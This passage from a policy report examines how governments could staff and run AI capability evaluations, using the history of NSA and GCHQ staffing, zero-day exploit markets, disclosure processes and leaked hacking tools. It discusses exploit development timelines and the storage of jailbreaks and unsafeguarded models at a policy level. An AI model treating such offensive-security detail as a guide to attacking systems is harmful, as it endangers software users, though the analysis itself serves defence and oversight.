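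The NSA's lead in differential cryptanalysis lasted longer. In this technique, an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. Some differences appear more often than they would by chance, which reveals information about the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990 and found that the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American standard since 1977, resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained that its designers had known about the attack by 1974 and had built the cipher to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their reasoning secret, because publishing it would have revealed the attack and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries.

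In the DES case, IBM's team discovered the attack for itself, so a company with the right problem could already match the NSA in the early 1970s. The NSA's lead over public research lasted 16 years partly because IBM agreed to keep the attack secret.

Few other employers would pay a mathematician to study ciphers full-time, and the agencies had problems and intercepted messages that outsiders never saw. Cocks heard about Ellis's idea from a colleague, Nick Patterson, within weeks of arriving, and solved it without a computer, reportedly in an evening. But computers were very important for breaking codes, and the NSA had some of the most powerful in the world, including Harvest, which IBM built for it and delivered in 1962. Many staff stayed for decades, so they could pass on in person what nobody was allowed to publish.

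Most of these advantages weakened after 1976. Cryptography became an ordinary university subject, banks and software companies needed people who understood it, and the growth of the internet greatly increased demand for people who could attack and defend networks.

### GCHQ's internet specialists

By early 2011 GCHQ was losing technical staff every month. Its director told MPs that "internet whizzes" were leaving for three times the salary, according to the *Annual Report 2010–2011* (2011) of the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies. GCHQ still had enough applicants overall. It had taken on 491 people in 2009/10 and broadly met its recruitment targets, except for speakers of rare languages.

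GCHQ was already paying something like market rates to contractors. It had 297 of them on daily rates, at an average cost of £145,138 a year each, compared with £44,534 for a full-time member of staff. The total difference was about £30 million a year, enough to give 1,000 employees an extra £30,000 each. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the staff average includes many people who weren't specialists, and GCHQ needed some of the contractors only for short projects. But GCHQ could find the money for expensive specialists more easily when they were contractors than when they were staff, and it named public sector pay limits as one reason for using contractors.

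The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee recommended that the government consider special bonuses, like those in the United States. The government replied in its *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Annual Report 2010–2011* (2011) that GCHQ already made retention payments, and that these and the appeal of its work helped "keep leaver rates low". GCHQ adopted a bonus system in January 2012, according to Computerworld's *GCHQ '3 times more likely' to lose cyber security skills*.

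Three months later, GCHQ told the committee that matters had got worse. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2011–2012* (2012) records that GCHQ was losing critical staff with advanced cyber skills at up to three times its corporate average of 3.4%, or about 10% a year. (The committee's comparison was with the rest of GCHQ, not with the private sector as in Computerworld's headline.) Three months was too short to judge the new bonuses, but the older payments had been in place longer and clearly hadn't been enough.

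GCHQ also paid some staff to leave because it had to shrink to stay within its budget. In 2010/11, 451 staff left and only 163.5 full-time equivalents joined. Of those who left, 255 took early retirement, at a cost of £23 million. Excluding early retirements, about 3.6% of staff left that year, close to the average GCHQ gave the committee. Losses among the few people technology companies most wanted were not visible in this low overall rate.

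By January 2013, GCHQ had introduced more flexible pay packages for internet specialists. The director told the Intelligence and Security Committee that a couple of people had withdrawn their resignations and that others who had been determined to leave now said they would stay. These anecdotes, from the head of the agency that introduced the packages, are the best public evidence that the packages worked. The committee thought it too early to tell whether they had solved the problem. The director expected GCHQ always to have fewer specialists than it wanted, and suggested judging the packages partly by whether people who had already left came back.

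More recent figures cover all staff and show a different problem. The Record's *GCHQ shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges* reported that GCHQ's staff fell by about 1% in the year to March 2022, and attributed the fall to slow hiring, the pay gap and the pandemic. GCHQ has grown since then but has missed its hiring targets by a wide margin. The table uses figures from the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025).

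| Financial year | New staff | Original target | Share of target met | Total staff at end of year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021/22 | 386 | 739 | 52% | 7,082 |
| 2022/23 | 586 | 820 | 71% | 7,162 |
| 2023/24 | 774 | 1,131 | 68% | 7,549 |

In 2022/23, GCHQ hired 586 people but grew by only 80, so about 500 must have left, or roughly 7% of its staff. The same calculation for 2023/24 gives about 5%. Both rates are higher than the 3.4% in 2012, but they are rough because the committee may not have counted recruits and total staff in the same way. They also don't separate cyber specialists from other staff who left.

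Pay only partly explains the missed targets. GCHQ lowered its 2023/24 target to 911 during the year because it couldn't recruit and vet people fast enough. The Stack reported that it had done the same the year before, cutting the target to 601. In 2022/23 the agencies also widened the pool of applicants by dropping a rule that at least one parent had to be British or from an approved country. Higher salaries wouldn't have sped up vetting, but they might have kept some applicants from taking other jobs while they waited.

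### The NSA's departures

The NSA had similar trouble a few years after GCHQ. The Washington Post's *NSA's top talent is leaving because of low pay, slumping morale* (2018) reported that the agency had lost several hundred hackers, engineers and data scientists since 2015. The Virginia Gazette's reprint, *NSA is losing talent over low pay, flagging morale and reorganization* (2018), gives the agency's own annual attrition rates as about 5.6% for staff in science, technology and mathematics, and 8% or 9% for hackers and for the people who watched for cyberattacks around the clock. One former official said some groups had lost almost half their people.

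Pay was one reason technical staff left the NSA. Private cybersecurity jobs could pay \$200,000 or more, so fairly junior people there could earn more than the NSA's top officials. In March 2017 VOA cited a former senior official who had heard from three serving officials that the agency had too little money for promotions and that some younger staff needed a second job to live near Washington.

Several other complaints had little to do with salary. In 2016 the director, Admiral Michael Rogers, began a reorganisation called NSA21, which merged the agency's spying and network defence. Some staff felt that it sidelined their work, and one called it "an enormous distraction". Another said that promotions rewarded seniority over skill. Purchasing rules made even simple open-source programming tools hard to get. After Edward Snowden and other contractors took secret material, new restrictions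 on data slowed people's work, and the search for more leakers made colleagues suspicious of one another. In *NSA Morale*, the security writer Schneier (2018) thought that the leak of the agency's hacking tools had hurt morale more than Snowden had.

Many NSA staff hired in a 1980s boom were also reaching retirement. The deputy director had been at the agency for 31 years, and a former head of its threat operations centre had retired after 33. The agency was filling its vacancies, but a senior official said most of the new people lacked the experience of those they replaced.

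These accounts come mostly from people who had left or were unhappy, so they explain why some people left but not how much each cause contributed. The published departure rates don't settle that question either, because the agency gave no earlier rates for comparison, and Rogers denied that departures had risen at all. The agency later raised pay, promoted more people and offered more chances to work at its other sites, which suggests that its managers came to accept at least part of the criticism.

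In 2025 the government decided to shrink the NSA. President Trump dismissed the director, General Timothy Haugh, in April, and press reports the following month said that the agency planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian posts, equivalent to nearly a tenth of the 21,000 civilians who worked at its headquarters in 2018. The NSA doesn't publish regular staffing figures, so outsiders can't tell how many technical specialists left or whether the agency had replaced them by 2026. If it made the cuts in full, the June 2026 order on covered frontier models gave new technical work to an agency that had just shrunk considerably. Voluntary departures make this worse if the people most willing to leave have the best offers elsewhere.

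### How serious these losses were

An annual leaving rate is easier to judge when converted to a length of service. If a constant share $h$ of staff leaves each year, people stay for about $1/h$ years on average.

| Group | Year reported | Leaving each year | Implied average service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCHQ, all staff | 2012 | 3.4% | 29 years |
| GCHQ, advanced cyber staff | 2012 | Up to 10% | At least 10 years |
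| NSA, science, technology and mathematics | 2018 | 5.6% | 18 years |
| NSA, hackers and cyberattack watch staff | 2018 | 8–9% | 11–13 years |

The staff turnover rates that the committee called "a matter of grave concern" in 2012 would be very good for an AI evaluator. AISI asks recruits to its cyber post to stay for at least two years, and the UK and US testing bodies have both changed leaders more often than every two years. The agencies worried because their specialists took years to train and the people who left may have been among the best, neither of which shows up in an average rate.

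The agencies' size also protected them. If each member of a 20-person NSA team had a 9% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least half would leave within three years would be about 1 in 80. An agency with hundreds of such teams would expect a few to lose at least half their people by chance in that time, and the rest of the agency could carry on.

A small evaluator is much more exposed to attrition. Even at the NSA's 9% rate, CAISSI could regularly lose the only people who understand a particular test. If it has six teams of four people, the chance that at least one team loses at least half its members in a single year is about 23%. The true risk is probably higher, because departures aren't independent. One former NSA employee said that people "tend to quit in packs", with one departure setting off others.

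### Ways to hold or borrow specialists

Governments try special pay first, and it can take years to set up. In December 2014, Congress authorised the Department of Homeland Security to create its own pay system for cyber staff. The department launched it in November 2021, nearly seven years later, which is more than twice as long as AISI has existed. The system sets pay by a person's skills instead of the usual federal grades, and at launch most salaries could go as high as the Vice President's, then $255,800. A new pay scheme for AI evaluators could face a similar delay, and the launch alone doesn't show that the department's scheme kept anyone. GCHQ was quicker because it worked within existing rules, and it introduced more flexible packages less than two years after the committee's first recommendation.

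Agencies have also employed specialists through research institutes outside the civil service. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit, has run a centre in Princeton for the NSA since the late 1950s. It later opened others in California and Maryland. Mathematicians there do classified work in a setting much like a university department, and cleared academics join them for summer programmes. The institute sets its own salaries and can offer research careers to people who wouldn't want to work inside a military agency.

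The Princeton centre's record shows that such a place can attract very good people. In the 1960s Leonard Baum and colleagues there developed and published a method for fitting statistical models to sequences, which researchers later used widely in speech recognition. Coppersmith, the IBM cryptographer who explained the design of DES, joined the centre in 2005. Patterson, who had told Cocks about Ellis's problem, moved there from GCHQ but then left for Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund. These few careers were chosen because they are well known, so they don't show whether people stay longer at the institute than at the NSA.

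Britain has had a newer version since 2005, when GCHQ and the University of Bristol set up the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research. Its fellows spend half their time on classified problems for GCHQ and half on their own research, which they can publish. This addresses one of the main drawbacks of secret work, which is that researchers can spend years on it and have nothing to show a future employer. Cocks couldn't claim public credit for his discovery for 24 years. The institute has lasted two decades and expanded beyond Bristol, so GCHQ presumably thinks it worth paying for, but that is only indirect evidence that it helps keep staff.

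The Heilbronn fellowship would be harder to copy for AI researchers. A mathematician can do original research with a library and time to think, so the half of the fellowship spent on open research costs little beyond the salary. An AI researcher may need a lot of computing power and access to good models for that half. A government could provide these, but the fellowship would then cost far more than Heilbronn's.

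Reservists cost less because they keep their ordinary jobs. In 2013 Britain's Ministry of Defence planned to recruit computer professionals into the reserves for cyber work and spare them much of the usual military training. The head of Defence Intelligence told the Intelligence and Security Committee about the plan before there were results to judge. The committee worried that much of the country's work on military cyber skills was still preparatory.

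Contractors fill gaps faster than any of these schemes. In 2011 an investigator for the Intelligence and Security Committee asked whether the agencies had become "trapped" into relying on contractors, particularly for IT, but found that the agencies had mostly kept enough expertise to set requirements and supervise the work. AI elicitation needs a higher standard, because a government that can only supervise a contractor's test cannot independently tell whether a better team would have got more out of the model.

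In 2012 GCHQ's director suggested hiring and training people in the expectation that they would leave for industry, where they could still be useful to the agency. This would give government some return on staff it can't pay enough to keep. The idea suits AI evaluation fairly well, since former government evaluators working at a developer would know what government testers need. But they might also know the weaknesses of the tests used on their new employer's models.

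### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

AI companies now hold most of the advantages that let the agencies lead in codebreaking. The companies have the models, the largest computers and the engineers who trained the systems, and they pay far more than any government evaluator. Someone who wants to work on the hardest problems in AI has good reason to join a developer, just as a mathematician in 1970 who wanted to work on the hardest problems in cryptography had good reason to join GCHQ or the NSA.

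The NSA could run whatever it liked on its Harvest computer. Today, Britain needs the developer's agreement to run a closed model on Isambard-AI, even though it owns the supercomputer.

Governments can offer researchers the chance to compare unreleased models from several developers, which no single company can. For a researcher interested in what AI can do in general, this may be the nearest thing to the intercepted messages that only GCHQ and the NSA could study. The advantage is much less secure, though, because AISI needs the developers' consent, while an agency collected its own intercepts without the target's permission. Even that consent didn't prevent the interruption in the autumn of 2026. If access becomes unreliable, AISI loses its test results and one of its best arguments to recruits.

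The agencies also attracted staff by offering work that would be illegal elsewhere. Daniel Ennis, the former head of the NSA's threat operations centre, said of the agency that "there are things you can do there that you can't do anywhere else". An NSA hacker can lawfully break into a foreign network, but a private employee could go to prison for it. An AI evaluator has no such legal monopoly, since a developer's own staff can run the same tests on its models and anyone can test an open-weight one. Appeals to the mission will therefore probably keep fewer people at an AI evaluator than they did at the NSA or GCHQ, even if the work matters just as much.

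Long careers are less valuable in AI than they were in codebreaking, at least for the people who work on models. What an NSA mathematician knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 was still secret and useful 15 years later, but a scaffold that gets the most out of this year's models may be obsolete by next year. Losing someone after a two-year term in government therefore does less harm, because much of their knowledge would have gone out of date anyway. Evaluation teams still need some long-term staff who remember why a test exists and which of its old results to distrust.

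Cryptographers at GCHQ gave up publishing in return for problems they couldn't work on elsewhere, and their secrecy protected the state's lead. Secrecy now makes hiring harder, because AI researchers build their careers on published work and have other employers to choose from. An organisation that evaluates AI models but doesn't publish has to offer them something else. Secrecy also wouldn't preserve a lead for long, because open-weight models follow close behind closed ones and researchers in many places are looking for better ways to use them.

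An evaluator needs to draw out as much from a model as a capable attacker could. That doesn't require the kind of lead the NSA had, since the attacker doesn't own the frontier laboratories either. The history is less discouraging for a government that wants a few dozen people who can keep up with the companies than for one that hopes to know more about AI than the companies do.

Governments also still know more than AI companies about how foreign states and criminals break into networks, and they employ people who do similar work. GCHQ has been expanding its ability to break into computer networks and met all five of its planned milestones for this in 2023/24. The Record reported that one of the agency's three AI priorities is to understand how adversaries use AI to improve their attacks. Officers with this experience could tell evaluators whether a model's attack resembles a skilled intruder's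 or merely solves an artificial exercise.

According to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a research programme shared by the agencies gave expertise and money to the AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner. Evaluators could extend this help by pairing machine-learning specialists on short terms with the agencies' intrusion experts, who stayed about ten years on average even at the highest attrition rate GCHQ reported. But the agencies may not have many experts to spare. In the last year for which it published figures, GCHQ hired 357 fewer people than it had originally planned.

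## How states find, buy and lose software vulnerabilities

The agencies' intrusion experts need flaws in other people's software, and the programmes that supply these flaws are the closest precedent for government elicitation. Like evaluators testing a model's abilities, teams searching for flaws try to find something hidden in a system before an adversary does, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that nothing remains hidden.

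The most valuable flaws are zero-day vulnerabilities, for which no fix is publicly available. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to get into a system or run the attacker's commands there. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four zero-days in Microsoft software.

### Three sources of supply

A state can have its own staff search for flaws. This takes years to set up, but the people who find a flaw also learn where similar ones are likely to be, and they can repair an exploit that uses it when a software update breaks the exploit. If they find nothing, they still know how thorough their search was.

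States can also hire companies to search for vulnerabilities. These companies often employ former intelligence staff and can pay more than an agency. The agency keeps the skills to test and adapt what it receives, but the company's staff get most of the practice at searching.

Buying from a broker is the quickest route, but the government learns the least from it. Brokers buy exploits from independent researchers and resell them. The Washington Post reported in 2013, from a leaked budget, that the NSA had set aside \$25.1 million that year for covert purchases of vulnerabilities. That is two and a half times what Congress now gives the Commerce Department's AI testing centre each year. Prices have risen since. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised \$5 million to \$7 million for a way into an iPhone, and a Russian broker, Operation Zero, had offered up to \$20 million the year before. Brokers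 don't publish what they actually pay.

A buyer may not learn what the flaw is. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The bureau said it hadn't bought the rights to the technical details, so it couldn't submit the flaw to the government process for deciding whether to tell Apple. The Washington Post later identified the company as Azimuth Security, an Australian firm that became part of the American defence contractor L3Harris.

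### RAND's study of zero-days

Governments say little about the software flaws they hold, so most of the public debate rested on guesswork until 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, then analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. A private group that RAND called BUSBY supplied the data. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the data ended.

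| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average life of an exploit after discovery of the flaw | 6.9 years |
| Shortest-lived quarter | Up to 1.5 years |
| Longest-lived quarter | More than 9.5 years |
| Share that others found and disclosed within 90 days (median) | 0.87% |
| Share that others found and disclosed within a year (median) | 5.76% |
| Share that others found and disclosed over all 14 years | 40% |
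| Time to build a working exploit (median) | 22 days |

RAND found that exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before the flaw became public, but a quarter lasted less than 1.5 years. If flaws became public at a constant rate, it would take about two years to lose a quarter of them, so the risk of disclosure seems to be higher soon after discovery. Nothing about a flaw, such as its type or the software it was in, reliably predicted how long it would last. Exploits that BUSBY bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, which RAND suggests may be a reason to develop exploits in-house.

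A low rediscovery rate strengthens the case for keeping flaws secret, because an adversary is less likely to have the same ones. But even a low rate adds up across a large stock or a long period. If the rate is 5.7% a year, an agency holding 100 flaws should expect others to find about six of them in the first year and about a quarter within five years.

These figures probably understate the risk. They count only the flaws that other people disclosed publicly, so they miss any that a foreign agency found and kept. BUSBY also had a stake in the subject. It had supplied exploits to states, and many of its members had worked for them, according to Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*. That makes its collection more like a government's than public bug lists are, but BUSBY could also choose what to share. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce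 Schneier and Christopher Morris used public data on more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that someone else independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. At that rate, other people would find between 56% and 67% of a stockpile within five years.

Overlap between searchers also gives a rough estimate of how much remains hidden. If one team finds $a$ flaws, another finds $b$, and $c$ are on both lists, the total is about

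$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c}.$$

Evaluators could use the same method. Suppose two teams separately test a model on 100 tasks. One gets it to solve 30, the other 28, and 21 tasks are on both lists. The method estimates that the model can solve 40 of the tasks, 37 of which the teams have found. It assumes that the teams work independently and that all the tasks are equally hard to elicit. Teams with similar scaffolds would miss the same tasks, so the true number could be much higher than 40.

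### Exploit development and the 30-day review

Under the June 2026 order, developers can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. In RAND's data, people built 31% of exploits within a week of finding the flaw and 71% within 31 days, but one in ten took more than 90 days. At that speed, a 30-day review would be long enough to build most exploits but not the hardest. The four days AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough for well under a third. RAND's figures also exclude the time spent searching for the flaw.

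AI has since made exploit development much faster. GLM-5.3 solved 130 exploit tasks with a six-hour limit in Z.ai's tests, while the quickest exploit in RAND's data took a person a day. The comparison isn't exact, because an exploit for a real operation has to be more reliable than one that passes a test. But evaluators no longer have to reserve most of a 30-day window for building exploits, and they need that time for improving scaffolds, repeating runs and reading transcripts. A trial comparing experts with and without the model is harder to fit into the window, because the unaided group would still work at roughly the speed RAND measured.

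Rediscovery has probably become more common too, since people who run similar models on the same code are likely to find some of the same flaws. An example is PHP, a programming language used by 70% of the world's websites, according to *What to know about the PHP bug* (CBS News). On 21 October 2026, its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. A review by AI companies had drawn serious attention to both in August (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*), but one of them had a history going back to an outside audit in 2024.

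PHP's security team had been unable to agree on a fix for months, partly because every option risked breaking other software. The flaw also seemed less urgent because nobody at the time knew how to use it to run an attacker's code on a server. A government makes the same mistake when it treats a model's failure in a weak test as evidence that the model is safe.

Attackers responded to the fixes quickly. *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the next day that the internet company Cloudflare had seen millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. By 27 October, CISA and outside researchers had confirmed that some attacks succeeded, according to *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026), though the threat had been slower to arrive than early warnings suggested. Attackers can use a published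 fix to locate the flaw, so these few days can't be compared directly with RAND's 22 days.

### Keeping a flaw or disclosing it

A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can keep it secret for spying or tell the maker, who can then fix it for all users, including the government's own citizens. It can't do both for long, because a fix usually makes the flaw useless for spying. An equities process is a procedure for making this choice.

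Ten US departments and agencies take part in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether the government discloses a software flaw or keeps it secret. Under the process's 2017 charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw submits it with a recommendation, and the others have five business days to say whether they agree. If they can't reach a consensus, a review board votes. In 2014, Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, published the main questions to consider in these decisions. They include how widely people use the software, how much harm an adversary could do with the flaw, how likely someone else is to find it, how badly the government needs the intelligence, and whether agencies could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it.

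Many of these questions have no measurable answer. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cites Dave Aitel and Matt Tait's argument that the process is poorly equipped to settle them. It adds that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose. RAND's figures point toward keeping flaws secret, but the higher rediscovery rate in *Taking Stock* makes the case for disclosure much stronger.

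The public can't easily check how often agencies disclose flaws rather than keep them. A government report that Senator Ron Wyden released in 2025 showed that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 they had considered in earlier years, but it didn't give the number they kept. Agencies can also leave a flaw out of the review process if an agreement with a foreign partner or a company restricts its use, so buying flaws can reduce oversight as well as the agencies' own skill.

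Britain has a similar process, which GCHQ described publicly in 2018. GCHQ's starting position is to disclose a flaw unless there is an overriding reason to keep it. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw, and harder cases go to a more senior board and then to a committee chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre. The final say inside GCHQ therefore belongs to an official whose job is defence, but who still works for an intelligence agency.

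Since September 2021, a Chinese rule has required companies that make or supply network products in China to report any flaw in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule also restricts publishing details before a fix exists and sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the maker. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry passes reports to bodies with links to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

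| | United States | Britain | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public basis | 2017 charter | 2018 GCHQ statement | 2021 regulation |
| Flaws covered | Those government agencies find or acquire | Those GCHQ knows about | Those companies learn about in their own products |
| Who decides or receives them | Ten departments and agencies | Panels led by GCHQ | Industry ministry |
| Time limit | Five business days for agencies to respond | None published for a first decision | 48 hours for a company to report |
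| Later review of flaws kept | Yearly | At least yearly | None published |

In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in a huge number of programs, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the tool. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it hadn't told the government promptly. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the new rule had probably caused a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese groups. Its main evidence was that the rise came in the rule's first year, so other causes are possible.

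The AI equivalent would be a law requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities. It would cost little, and a government would learn what developers know, but not what their tests had missed.

### The American and Chinese supply chains

Winnona DeSombre Bernsen compared the two countries' supplies of exploits in *Crash (exploit) and burn* (2025), another Atlantic Council report. The United States buys mainly through large defence contractors and demands very stealthy, reliable exploits from suppliers it trusts. Small teams struggle to win contracts, so they often sell through middlemen, who raise prices and leave buyer and seller knowing little about each other. Their income is irregular because a software update can make months of work on an exploit worthless before anyone buys it.

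Chinese agencies buy from many more companies than American agencies do, on shorter contracts, and outsource some of the hacking itself. They also keep using exploits after a fix comes out, against victims who haven't installed it. China trains far more people in offensive skills than the United States does, while American buyers depend partly on researchers abroad.

Both markets are secretive, so outsiders can't count each country's exploits or say whose are better. The comparison is more useful as a lesson about purchasing. An American evaluator that hired elicitation teams only through large contractors would probably miss small groups with unusual methods, one of which may build the best scaffold. A Chinese-style system would reach those groups but would be harder to keep secure.

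### How agencies lost their tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The most damaging, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows to take over computers over a network. The Washington Post reported that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017, the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later, and on 12 May an attack called WannaCry used it to spread through computers that still lacked the fix.

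WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The following month, Russian military hackers used the same tool in the NotPetya attack, which cost about \$10 billion by the White House's estimate. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

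The CIA suffered its own loss at about the same time. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of documents describing the agency's hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, had taken them about a year earlier, and a jury convicted him in 2022.

A CIA task force reviewed the loss in October 2017, and Wyden released part of its report in 2020. The task force found that the unit had put building tools ahead of protecting them. Staff shared administrator passwords, the unit had no effective controls on removable drives, and users had indefinite access to old data. The system didn't properly record what users did, so the task force could only estimate that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes had been taken. It also acknowledged that the CIA might never have noticed the theft if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them.

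Contractors have the same weakness. Trenchant, the L3Harris business that absorbed Azimuth, sells exploits to the US government and its close allies. In October 2025 its former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Over about three years, he had taken at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. Prosecutors put the company's loss at \$35 million. According to press reports, Williams had overseen Trenchant's inquiry into the leak.

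### The AI vulnerability clearinghouse

In its June 2026 order, the White House also told the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and industry to form a clearinghouse within 30 days for the software flaws that AI was beginning to find in large numbers. The clearinghouse is meant to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, check the flaws they find, and decide which fixes should come first. Companies can choose whether to take part.

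The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. It said intake had begun but didn't say how many flaws had been received or how many of those companies had fixed. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that officials would use closed frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws. A senior official described the rise in discoveries as a "step function change".

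In August, CISA and the Treasury released a tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps staff check whether a reported flaw is real, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. It works alongside CISA's existing platform for passing flaws to software makers. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the tool doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called that month for "ruthless prioritization", because organisations can't fix every flaw that AI finds.

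SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. Critics quoted in Muncaster's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (2026) said that coordination doesn't supply the engineers needed to install fixes. The PHP case supports their argument, because PHP's small team of core developers had known about one flaw for up to two years. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. CISA has its own staffing problem because the head of its vulnerability response work was leaving in the autumn, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA vulnerability response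 chief departing agency after nearly six years* (2026).

Companies also have reasons not to report vulnerabilities. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) includes a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*) that companies had little detail about how the government would protect them, which matters most when a flaw has no fix yet. The main law that shields companies that share such information was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

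A central list of unfixed flaws would also be a target for groups like the Shadow Brokers. SC Media noted that the administration hadn't said at the launch how it would protect sensitive data. The safest approach would be to keep each report only until the software's maker has a fix, and to measure success by how quickly reports leave the system.

### What carries over to elicitation

Outsourcing is riskier for elicitation than for exploits. A government that buys an exploit can run it to see whether it works. It can also check a contractor's high score by repeating the run with the contractor's scaffold, but it can't check a low score without redoing the elicitation. Governments can therefore safely buy high scores, for instance by paying any outside team that beats their own, but they need skilled staff of their own to judge low scores.

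Those staff also have to keep their tools working. RAND estimated in a later report that maintaining at least five working cyber weapons would cost \$125 million to \$375 million over five years, or \$5 million to \$15 million per weapon each year if there were only five. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long each flaw will stay usable. Scaffolds cost far less but also go out of date, so a government can't pay a contractor for one good scaffold and expect to use it for years.

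Secrecy can hide mistakes. The CIA's unit could leave its passwords unprotected for years because few outsiders could inspect it, and the public still can't tell whether American agencies keep too many software flaws secret. A classified elicitation programme could also keep using a bad scaffold or too small a token budget without anyone noticing. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a successful test produces working attacks. But an evaluator can publish its token budgets, the number of attempts and whether it fine-tuned the model, since none of these details reveals an attack. To check the work it can't publish, it can have a second team with security clearance repeat some of its tests. GCHQ's process is a partial precedent, because an independent commissioner oversees how the agency uses it.

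Whatever an evaluator stores could leak. A thorough testing programme accumulates working exploits, jailbreaks, training examples for dangerous tasks and perhaps fine-tuned models with no safeguards, which together would save an attacker much of the evaluator's work. The failures at the CIA and Trenchant suggest that evaluators should log every copy, delete material when a test no longer needs it, give nobody access to everything, and have outsiders investigate suspected leaks. Deleting transcripts makes old results harder to check, so evaluators might keep scores and settings for years but working attacks only briefly.

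Software vulnerabilities differ from AI capabilities in what can be done after they are discovered. Microsoft had released a patch before WannaCry spread, and computers with the patch were safe from EternalBlue. A developer's restrictions on a closed model work a little like a patch, but nothing similar exists for a model whose weights are public.

Timing matters more in elicitation than in handling software flaws. An agency that keeps a software flaw secret reviews the decision every year and can still tell the maker later, as American agencies apparently did with some of the flaws they disclosed in 2023. If evaluators miss an open-weight model's ability before release and find it a year later, no one can withdraw the model.

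## Which kind of organisation should do the testing

Whether evaluators find such an ability in time depends partly on where they work. In Britain, a civilian institute, AISI, does the testing. The United States divides the work between CAISI, a small unit in a standards agency, and the NSA, an intelligence agency. American policy groups and legislators have also suggested using private companies or federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which the government pays for and contractors run.

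| | Civilian institute (AISI) | Standards-agency unit (CAISSI) | Intelligence agency (NSA) | FFRDC | Private evaluator under contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Long public record of elicitation | Respected but very small team | Expert hackers, elicitation record secret | Expert in security, little public record of elicitation | Varies, some among the best |
| Pay freedom | Allowance on top of civil service pay | Special scales, little money to use them | Special scales | Sets its own salaries | Almost complete |
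| Access to closed models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, under the June order | Through its sponsor | Whatever the client or developer grants |
| Classified knowledge | Through GCHQ | Through cleared staff and other agencies | Its own | Cleared staff and secure buildings | Little, unless staff have clearance |
| Independence | From developers, not from ministers | From developers, less clearly from the White House | From developers, but it uses the models | From developers, not from its sponsor | Often relies on developers for work |
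| Publication | Regular | Some methods, few results | Almost none | If the sponsor agrees | If the contract allows |

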